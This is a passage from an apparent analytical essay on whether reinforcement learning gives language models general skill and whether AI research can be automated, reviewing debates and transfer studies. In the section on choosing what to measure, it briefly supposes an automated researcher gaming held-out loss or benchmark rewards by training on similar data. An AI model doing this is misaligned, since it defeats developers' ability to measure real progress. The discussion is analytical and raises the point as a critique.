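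A model could still learn a method of learning that is narrow. Trying every button works on a door that responds instantly, but not in a chip factory, where a trial may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes trained networks, which generalise badly (one trained on chess is poor at Go), from learning algorithms, which generalise well (the one behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games). Greenblatt's fast learner falls between the two, because it is a way of learning that exists only as a network's trained behaviour. It might work almost anywhere, as AlphaZero's algorithm does across board games, or only in situations that resemble its practice. Forethought says that generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited".

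GPT-3 is the best precedent for the view that training on varied tasks gives general skill. The essayist Gwern argues that predicting text from the whole internet involves such varied and difficult problems that learning to do it was enough to produce meta-learning, or learning how to learn, although OpenAI had not designed the model for this. But GPT-3 learned from every token, while RL often gives a single score for a long rollout. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) argued for similar reasons that RL algorithms are much less efficient than supervised learning at absorbing large amounts of varied data. This objection has lost some force since then, because RL on language models now starts from a pretrained model that can already learn in context, and it is easier for RL to strengthen an ability the model sometimes shows than to create a new one.

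### What this view predicts

If varied training gives general skill, the transfer ratio should rise with the number of kinds of task, even when the total amount of training stays the same. Ten thousand tasks from a hundred kinds of environment should help a model more in a new environment than ten thousand tasks from one kind. Larger models should also transfer more from the same training.

How quickly generalisation improves with more training may depend on how complicated the tasks are. *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization* called for experiments on how the computation needed for good generalisation grows with the complexity of the problem. It was a response to results from XLand, DeepMind's large collection of simulated games. Even if generalisation improves quickly with training on simple games, it might not do so with training on the tasks that make up real jobs.

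Greenblatt's mechanism also predicts how a model's performance should change over repeated attempts at a task. A model that has learned how to learn may start badly in a new environment but improve quickly with each try, whereas one that has only acquired a longer list of skills may start well because part of the environment is familiar, but should then improve little. Two models could both average 40 percent over ten attempts at an unfamiliar job, one by scoring about 40 percent throughout and the other by climbing from 10 to 70. Only the second result would support Greenblatt, so the average score alone is not enough to test the mechanism.

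Developers could check this by keeping some environments out of training, as Greenblatt suggests. They would also need to compare models with the same pretraining. The commenter on Millidge's essay asked whether more varied training makes a model generalise further, or whether generalisation depends entirely on how well the model learned to predict text beforehand. If it depends entirely on pretraining, a better base model will generalise further however narrow its RL, and buying a wider range of environments will not help.

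## The view that AI research can be automated without wide transfer

Even if training on a wider range of environments does little for a model's general skill, RL could still bring general progress by making models good at one job, AI research. A model that excelled at this job would find better training methods, and its developer would use those methods to build successors that are better at everything else. The successors' skill at law or management would come from the new methods, so it would not have to transfer from the first model's practice at research.

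Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project distinguish an AI that can take over AI research, and perhaps nothing else, from one that could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second, because the first can build better AIs. Tadepalli regards that step as the main point of disagreement about superintelligence.

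### Patel's argument

Patel, who had dismissed this idea in December 2025, made a detailed case for it in November 2026. Patel's essay and the later replies to critics amount to this argument:

1. AI has become very strong at well-specified problems in mathematics, where a program can check the result.
2. Much AI research is also well specified. It has measurable goals, such as a lower loss on held-out text, so RL can train a model to pursue them.
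3. The improvements that such a model finds will usually help in many fields, because learning methods are general.
4. A model that is skilled only at AI research can therefore produce general progress.

The main example from mathematics is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, 10,000 AI agents produced it in 88 hours using 130 billion tokens, which Patel equates to about 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, explained that models do better the longer they reason, and that dividing the work among agents avoids waiting years for a result. Dividing the work is less efficient than one long chain of reasoning because no agent has all the context.

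Loss on held-out text, Patel's example of a measurable goal, shows how well a model predicts text that its developer kept out of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open maths problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.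 In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Patel cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as evidence that improvements spread. Its inventors wanted better machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers tested the first reasoning models on school maths and simple coding problems, and such models are now useful in many fields.

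The transformer spread from translation to images as a method, but developers had to train new models on images because the translation model's skill did not carry over. A better learning method may therefore do little in a field with no data to learn from, which is the bottleneck Reed and Tadepalli have in mind. Patel replies that the main recent improvements in pretraining data came from better filtering and better artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

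Patel also compares GPT-3 with GPT-6, which is still narrow by human standards but does almost everything far better. If automated researchers could achieve another jump of that size, Patel expects the result to be about as general as a person. But companies also bought far more computing power and expert-made training tasks between those two models, so the comparison does not show how large a jump improved research methods could produce alone.

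### What Greenblatt adds

In the August 2026 debate with Patel, Greenblatt gave two reasons why machine learning may suit AI even better than mathematics does. The first is that partial progress is easier to measure. If the goal is to reach a certain loss twice as fast, a researcher can tell when a new method is halfway there, whereas it is often unclear how close an unfinished proof is to completion. This matters for RL because a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score. If sixteen attempts at a proof fail, they would all score zero. Sixteen attempts to speed up training would almost always get different scores, so the model could learn from the better ones even if none reached the goal.

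The other reason is that improvements in machine learning tend to stack. Ten changes that each make training 7 percent more efficient would together nearly double its efficiency if they didn't interfere with one another. Greenblatt says they usually don't, though it depends on the details. An automated researcher could therefore achieve a lot through small discoveries alone.

Greenblatt also argued that AI could transform the world even if it excelled only at AI research, chip design, building chip factories, running other factories, and designing and operating robots. Such systems could build vastly more computing hardware, a result Greenblatt calls an "industrial explosion". Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships, telegraphs and machine guns, and so hardly needing to be good at persuading Parliament.

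This means AI would not have to transfer its skills to courtrooms and boardrooms, but the list still goes far beyond AI research. A chip factory gives slow and expensive feedback, and practice at training small language models may be poor preparation for work there. AI would need to transfer skills between these branches of engineering, practise each one separately, or use the better learning methods that Patel expects automated research to find.

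### Solving problems and choosing them

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), argues that automating proof would not automate the deepest parts of mathematics. Computers took over numerical calculation in the 20th century and later much of the rearranging of formulas, and AI is now taking over proof. Ord ranks asking good questions and founding new fields above proof. New fields such as probability theory allow people to ask questions they could not previously have stated.

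Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need to know which statements to prove. One line of a journal page can hold more different statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so rating possible questions one by one would take too long. A mathematician has to arrive at good questions without first generating all the bad ones. Ord compares this to forming hypotheses in science, which makes the objection relevant to AI research too. He says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask good questions. No good benchmark exists for this skill, so developers lack a good reward for training it.

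Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because work on them may lead to new concepts. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and Patel argues that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, supports this contrast. It describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse one if machines can produce them without it. A more efficient training method, by contrast, is just as useful to a company if nobody understands why it works.

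Patel concedes that AI's successes in mathematics have come more from tasks such as finding counterexamples than from devising theories. In the August debate, Patel had raised a worry like Ord's, using the example of scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size and training data. To discover them, someone had to decide that scaling was worth studying, and that decision took longer to produce results than a tweak that lowers a small model's loss. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. This is a weak reply, because ideas that are easy to explain can be hard to find. In Ord's example, someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

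The history of AI gives Greenblatt's side better support. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. Greenblatt similarly thinks that RL on written-out reasoning could have produced interesting results with GPT-3 if researchers had got many small details right. If so, the field lacked careful attempts more than deep ideas, and AI agents could make huge numbers of attempts. Both judgements are made in hindsight, though, when it is much easier to tell which ideas and details matter.

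### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu, who criticised Patel's essay on X, objects to the premise about measurable goals. In the criticism, which Patel's co-host read out, Wu argues that someone has to define a metric the model cannot game before the model can improve on it. Wu calls turning vague aims into such metrics "most of the game of making AGI" and says it requires its own data and environments.

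Wu's objection applies even to held-out loss, the most developed of Patel's metrics. An automated researcher told to lower the loss on OpenAI's code could do so by adding a lot of similar code to the training data, without discovering a better way to learn. The loss also doesn't reflect what later training adds. The Rupture Brief reports figures from Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan for GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. An automated researcher that used only this loss would have found no benefit from the training that separates the two models.

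Patel offers several broader measures, including how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open maths problems it can solve, and how fast an AI trained on no text written after 1700 could work out general relativity. None of these depends on a particular way of building AI. Patel adds that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once, so a developer could be suspicious of a method that improved only one.

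These measures seem better suited to checking progress than to serving as rewards. A company can hold back a few new games for an occasional test. But if it rewards automated researchers for their models' scores on unseen games, the researchers can train those models on thousands of similar games, and no new game will be very unfamiliar. The relativity test would require pretraining a model on old texts for each method under study. It would also provide no guidance while every model failed, unless it gave credit for partial progress.

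Patel had put a practical version of this problem to Greenblatt in August. People at OpenAI had to try GPT-4.5 before they could tell that it was disappointing. Automated researchers would need to know whether a new model could run a business or negotiate a trade deal, and developers cannot easily reproduce such work in a contained environment. Greenblatt replied that they could keep some environments out of training as a test, and try the model on unfamiliar real tasks for a few days. Success in these tests would suggest, though not prove, that the model could manage longer tasks.

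### Decisions that are expensive to score

Patel's argument requires skill to transfer within AI research, though not from AI research to law or politics. The premise about measurable goals holds best for small experiments. In one environment Greenblatt described, a model uses eight chips to train another model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and tries to improve the result. In another, the model has to find a bug planted in the training code. Practice on such tasks automates the whole job only if the skill carries over to decisions whose results are expensive to score.

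Greenblatt told Patel that the hardest of these to verify are probably decisions about large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. Researchers have to decide which large tests to run before the main training run, what to include in that run, and how to choose settings when the evidence is unclear. If a small experiment uses eight chips for an hour and a full training run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, the full run uses as much compute as 27 million small experiments. At that scale, no company could repeat the full run sixteen times to give RL a group of scores to compare.

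Mathematics is a poor precedent on this point. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also had to go well beyond the problems they had practised on, so their success is evidence that skill can carry over from smaller problems to a famous open one. But checking a long proof by computer takes far less computation than finding one, whereas the only conclusive way to check a training method at full scale is to carry out the training.

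Greenblatt expects enough transfer for AI to become good at these decisions, and suggests several ways to reduce how much transfer is needed. Researchers could get better at predicting large runs from small ones. Companies could get more tries by training smaller leading models, which Greenblatt thinks they already do to some extent. Models could also practise on short fine-tuning runs of large models, which cost much less than pretraining one. Finally, a company could turn its own research into training tasks once it had the results. Models would then be scored on the decisions that matter, but the largest experiments would provide only a few examples.

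## Do gains from maths and code carry over to other reasoning?

Researchers have studied transfer most closely between written subjects, because a few graphics chips are enough to train a small model with RL on maths alone and then test it on law or medicine. In these studies, RL on maths usually improves performance in coding and sometimes in science, but seldom in law, finance or medicine. The results vary a lot, and much of the variation seems to depend on what the model learned before RL.

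### Training on one subject

Hu and colleagues compared their 18 released models with the models they started from, using 16 tests of maths, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in the others. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. The average drop in the other subjects is due to three models that each fell by more than 23 points. Without those three, the average is a gain of 1.3 points, and if the one model that gained 24 points is also excluded, it is close to zero.

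Some of these swings probably don't reflect changes in reasoning. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a coding model, gained 30 points at code and lost 23 elsewhere in its 7-billion-parameter version, while the 14-billion version gained about 25 points both at code and elsewhere. Fino1-8B, a finance model, scored 1.3 percent on PubMedQA, down from its base model's 3.3 percent. PubMedQA is a medical test with three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 percent. Both models must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read, the same problem Lyu found in other models.

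Training on maths or code improved scores in both subjects but not on knowledge-heavy tests, a difference the overall average doesn't show. Models trained only on maths gained 2.2 points at maths and 4.8 at code, and models trained only on code gained 9.5 at code and 15.4 at maths. Models trained on maths, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-heavy tests.

Hu and colleagues trained three models themselves, one each on maths, code and knowledge-heavy questions. All three started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. The maths model gained 3.1 points on maths and lost 1.8 across the other tests, a transfer ratio of about −0.6. It improved at code, but lost more on the knowledge-heavy tests. The model trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at maths and got worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that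 loosely structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. Another possible explanation is that any RL gives a model practice at working through problems, which helps with maths, but such a small model cannot reason its way to legal or medical facts it never learned.

The results depended somewhat on the starting model. After RL on maths, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points on maths and 1.4 on other subjects, a ratio of about 0.2. The gain on other subjects was small but statistically significant. In the 1.5-billion model, the gap between maths and other subjects grew during training and then levelled off.

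### Subjects that gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on six subjects. Their training set, Guru, has 92,000 examples in maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a program's output without running it. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they trained separate copies on 3,000 examples from a single subject, and another copy on all 18,000 examples from the six subjects combined.

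Maths, code and science scores rose substantially after RL on other subjects, while logic, simulation and table scores rose mainly after RL on the same subject. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the Qwen models were trained on a lot of maths, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL gets them to use abilities they already have. The other subjects were rarer in pretraining, so the models have to learn them during RL.

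This explanation is plausible, but difficulty could account for part of the pattern. Within maths, training on other subjects raised scores on the easier MATH-500 much more than on the harder AIME. Scores barely rose on the tests where they started lowest, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Rare tasks also tend to be hard for the model, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

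The choice of training problems also affected transfer. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME than without this filtering (21.7 percent against 15.8) but lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test (73.1 against 82.3). A developer that selects tasks to raise one exam score may therefore get less transfer to other tasks.

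A model trained on all six subjects at once did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. This suggests that one model can learn many skills, but not that variety gives it general skill. The study's best evidence on general skill comes from two tests outside the six subjects: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly, and LiveBench, a mixed set of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru led its best competitor by 7.9 points over the full set of 17 tests. But it scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General Reasoner, an earlier model trained mostly on science and engineering questions. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly tied with its best competitor on IFEval and led by 5.5 points on LiveBench. Variety may have helped the larger model, but results from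 six subjects are only weak evidence about training on thousands of environments.

### Maths rewards and chat rewards

The studies so far used training questions with known answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also trained on open-ended chat requests. A program cannot check responses to these, so a reward model trained on people's preferences scored them without a correct answer to compare them with. The researchers gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model the same amount of RL on either 5,000 questions with known answers or 5,000 chat requests. In the two chat tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another model judges the responses.

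| Test (percent) | Before RL | RL on maths, with a verifier | RL on chat, with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Transfer was stronger from chat to maths than from maths to chat. Chat training gave nearly all the benefit of maths training on MATH-500 and HumanEval, and fell behind only on the hardest problems. Maths training gave 45 percent of the benefit of chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71 percent on Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same asymmetry.

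Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the maths prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9 to 34.3. On a broader set of web questions, the same change raised it from 35.1 to 47.8. So good chat performance needed both a reward that reflects the quality of the whole response and prompts that allow varied responses.

After RL on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 76.4 percent on MATH-500 and 83.5 percent on HumanEval, and a further 4,000 prompts added little. Such quick improvement suggests that the base model could already do the maths and RL made it do so more often, rather than that the chat prompts taught it mathematics. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because only 1.8 percent of answers before training had correct reasoning but the wrong format. The reward model may also have given correct answers higher scores, since people generally prefer them.

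Chat training beat maths training on AlpacaEval 2 with both judges, but the size of its lead is less certain. The lead was 31 points with the first judge and 13 with the second, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### RL compared with imitation

Huan and colleagues asked whether the way a model learns maths affects its other skills. They evaluated more than 20 released reasoning models. Most of those that were strong at maths failed to carry the improvement over to other areas, but RL-trained models carried it over more than models trained by imitation. To compare the two methods directly, the researchers trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same set of maths questions. One copy received RL, with a reward for the right final answer. Others received supervised fine-tuning on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, filtered to keep only those with correct answers.

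The two methods gave similar results in maths, where the average score on four tests rose from 27.7 percent to 53.8 with RL and to 49.8 with imitation of the larger model's long reasoning. They differed greatly on other tasks. The score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with RL but fell to 21.9 with imitation. The average on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with RL but fell to 21.1 with imitation.

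Some of that damage may again be in how the model presents its answers. The imitation-trained model scored 2.3 percent on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts. Random yes-or-no answers would have scored far higher, so the model may have kept the relevant knowledge but stopped answering in the expected way. This is still a loss for users, but it is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

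Huan and colleagues tried to explain the difference by measuring how much each method had changed the model. RL changed the predicted probabilities of tokens much less than imitation did, and the words it affected most were connectives such as "But" and "So". The evidence from the model's internal activations is weaker. On the tests that need little reasoning, the activations had shifted by almost the same amount with RL (36.9 units) as with imitation of long reasoning (38.2), although the scores were more than 30 points apart.

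In the version of their study presented at a 2026 conference, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, whether through RL or supervised fine-tuning. RL is on-policy, and supervised fine-tuning can be too, if developers train the model on its own correct solutions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares RL with this kind of fine-tuning on the same prompts and treats the fine-tuning as a strong competitor. If on-policy training is the cause, RL has no special ability to generalise, and its advantage over ordinary imitation is that it changes the model less.

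### Does RL add skills or make them more reliable?

A model that learns only from its own attempts might never learn anything it could not already do. Researchers test this with pass@k. If each of the k attempts at a problem is independent and succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.02), its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@100 is about 87 percent. A model can therefore be said to be able to solve a problem even if it fails on almost every attempt.

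RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 2 percent of attempts. After RL, the model solves one of them on 60 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2 to 30 percent, but average pass@100 falls from 87 to 50 percent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, code and problems with images, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.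 In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL they studied made existing skills more reliable but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. The base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version solved. It also gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitation can therefore add skills that the base model lacked, although Huan and colleagues found that it damages others.

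With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases included at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found the same crossing in code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

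Other researchers argue that the training in such studies was too short or covered too familiar a subject. A 2025 project called ProRL ran RL for much longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* cites it for the claim that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Cheng and colleagues, this happens particularly in areas where the base model struggles.

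Cheng and colleagues also found that a base model does not always overtake its RL-trained version as k grows. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every k they tried. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who lives in which house from a list of clues, both sizes solved problems that their base models did not. Pass@k also depends on how random the sampling is, and RL makes a model's attempts more alike. Cheng and colleagues recovered some of the loss at large k by making the sampling more random, but Yue and colleagues found that this did not close the gap in their models.

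Whether RL teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable matters less for automated research than it might seem. A success rate of 2 percent is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt, and much research has no verifier that can. Reliability can also make new tasks possible. If a project needs 20 steps in a row to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it 12 percent of the time, while one that is right 99 percent of the time completes it 82 percent of the time. RL could therefore turn a model that usually fails at a project into one that usually completes it, without teaching it any new steps.

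### What pretraining has to supply

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a mathematical version of the argument that RL only strengthens what is already there. They consider RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If Q is the probability that the base model answers a question correctly, the best possible model under this objective answers correctly with probability

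Qa / (1 − Q + Qa)

where a is larger when the penalty is weaker. This means that RL multiplies the odds of success by a. If a = 50, a success rate of 2 percent becomes about 50 percent, but a rate of one in a million becomes only 50 in a million, and zero stays zero.

The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because a has no upper limit and both Cheng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues trained without any penalty. In practice, RL is still limited by its need for some successes to reward. With a success rate of 2 percent, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 28 percent of the time, and with a rate of one in a million it almost never does. The theorem also considers each question separately. In a real network, practice on an easy question changes the parameters that the model uses on a hard one, and may raise the chance of a first success there. The formula does not determine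 whether this transfer happens.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025, a different Yue) tested this directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models from scratch, so they knew everything the models had read. The models had only 100 million parameters and learned from artificial word problems, for example about animals in a zoo. The researchers controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

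In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and RL then used 200,000 samples from one of several ranges of operation counts. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues also found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not have this effect.

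So the two sides of the dispute had been studying tasks of different difficulty. RL makes a model more reliable at tasks it already does well, and can extend its abilities when the training tasks are just beyond them. This extension counts as transfer, but only to harder versions of the same task.

A second experiment varied the story around the arithmetic, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The pretraining data included one story in problems of every length and a second story only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. RL then used both stories at every length. When the second story made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems about it during RL. At 1 percent, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

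Zhang and colleagues describe this as a condition for transfer, but the models had already practised on the second story during RL. The result is in one way stronger than a failure of transfer, because even direct practice did not work without a small amount of relevant pretraining. However, the 1 percent figure comes from an artificial setting and is little guide to how much legal or medical text a large model would need in pretraining.

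This helps explain the results from real models. Ni and colleagues found that RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on MATH-500 but only 5.2 on PharmDB, a clinical test. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.4 points on MATH-500 but 16.7 on PharmDB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen models respond well to RL on maths because they received mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that uses text resembling the later RL tasks. In their experiments, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems, using the same total computation. A developer who uses mid-training but reports only the RL may credit RL with abilities that came from mid-training.

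### When transfer appears within a subject

The arithmetic experiments used one tiny model size, so they cannot show how transfer changes as models grow. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, varied size within a single subject, reasoning about cause and effect. Each problem gives the model a network of ten yes-or-no variables, with all the relevant probabilities, and asks it to calculate another probability. The questions are of three types:

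- Association: the grass is wet, so how likely is it that it rained?
- Intervention: if someone switches on the sprinkler, how likely is the grass to be wet?
- Counterfactual: the grass is wet, but would it have been wet if the sprinkler had stayed off?

These examples are simplified; the real problems use abstract variables. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one type and tested them on all three types. RL gave better results than supervised fine-tuning on the types the model had not been trained on at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but not at 3 billion. The gap on each type between models trained on it and models trained on another type generally shrank as model size increased.

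The models' written reasoning suggests why. Answering these questions usually requires adding up probabilities over variables that the question does not mention. Before RL, all the models tried this step by step. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models succeeded often enough for RL to reward them, and they moved towards removing one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one large sum. This method also works for other types of question. The 3-billion-parameter model's calculations were nearly always wrong, so it learned to skip the working and guess.

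Counterfactual questions remained hard for models of every size, and RL did not beat supervised fine-tuning when models were both trained and tested on them. The models never tried the standard method, which builds a second copy of the network for the imagined situation, so RL had no successful attempts at it to reinforce. Hints in the prompt made little difference.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning was unequal because, in the main experiments, the RL-trained models could write out their reasoning while the fine-tuned ones had to answer immediately. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that had no extra training but could write out its reasoning beat a fine-tuned one that could not. The finding about size and prior ability does not depend on this comparison, because it also holds among the RL-trained models alone.

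### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from RL transfer poorly, but Huan and colleagues find that they transfer well. Their conclusions differ largely because they started from different models and defined "another subject" differently. The figures below are for RL on maths, in percentage points.

| Study | Model before RL | Gain at maths | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
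| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, already trained to imitate R1 | 3.1 | −1.8 on code and knowledge-heavy tests |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion, already trained to follow instructions | 6.5 | 1.4 on code and knowledge-heavy tests |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 8.2 on MATH-500 | 24.4 on HumanEval, none on GPQA |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3 base, 14 billion | 26.2 | 9.5 on science, code and medical tests |

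The transfer ratio is about 0.36 without the planning test ACPBench, where the base model seemed to be failing for some simpler reason.

RL on almost anything can teach a base model to finish its answers, follow instructions and work through a problem before replying, and these habits help in every subject. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already do this, so RL taught them skills more specific to maths, which transferred less. If this explanation is right, the large gains in base models are real but mostly happen once, and a second round of RL on maths should improve code less than the first.

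The results also depend on the choice of tests. All of these studies found that maths training improves performance on code in at least some models. Hu and colleagues combined code with law, finance and medicine, so losses in those subjects hid the gain in code.

Studies also disagree on whether RL on maths improves scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It raised the score from 42.6 to 57.7 percent in the study by Huan and colleagues, but left it at 43.4 percent in the study by Yin and colleagues. Yin and colleagues limited each training attempt to 3,072 tokens, and their model reached only 14 percent on AIME, a maths exam, while Huan and colleagues' model reached 56 percent on the 2024 exam. Learning to reason at length may have helped the latter model with science, although the two models also differed in size and training data.

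The findings on size also look contradictory, but they can both be true. Lu and colleagues saw better transfer in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues report that gains grew faster with size on trained subjects than on others. A larger model may improve more on every subject, including untrained ones, while improving most on the subjects it was trained on. Hu and colleagues' evidence on size is weaker because they compared released models from a few families, whose training differed in other ways.

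### From small models to frontier ones

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and the training runs are very small by industry standards. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues trained a single model on 92,000 examples, using 160 GPUs for about three days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. Many of the tasks that leading companies train on also take far longer than answering a written question.

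There are good reasons to expect more transfer in frontier models. They are pretrained on more text about every subject, so fewer subjects should lack the small amount of pretraining that RL needs. They succeed at least occasionally on far more tasks, so RL has more successes to reinforce. Their developers also train them on many subjects at once, so experiments that train on maths alone don't reflect how any leading company trains its models.

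But results from small models may also overstate the benefits. Much of the transfer in these studies comes from bringing out abilities that the model gained in pretraining but wasn't using, and a frontier model has already had several rounds of training that bring out such abilities. Another thousand maths environments would improve its legal work only if they taught it something new that is useful in law. None of the single-subject experiments tests this, because even the models that Hu and colleagues trained had received far less RL beforehand than a leading model does now.

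Forecasts about frontier models should therefore not use the table's transfer ratios directly. The dependence on earlier training is a safer guide because it appeared in artificial arithmetic, causal reasoning and ordinary benchmarks, and in models from 100 million to 32 billion parameters. It implies that a company will get the most from RL in areas where its model already succeeds some of the time. Where the model never succeeds, better pretraining or examples to imitate may help more than further practice in other subjects.

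## Do agents trained in some environments do better in new ones?

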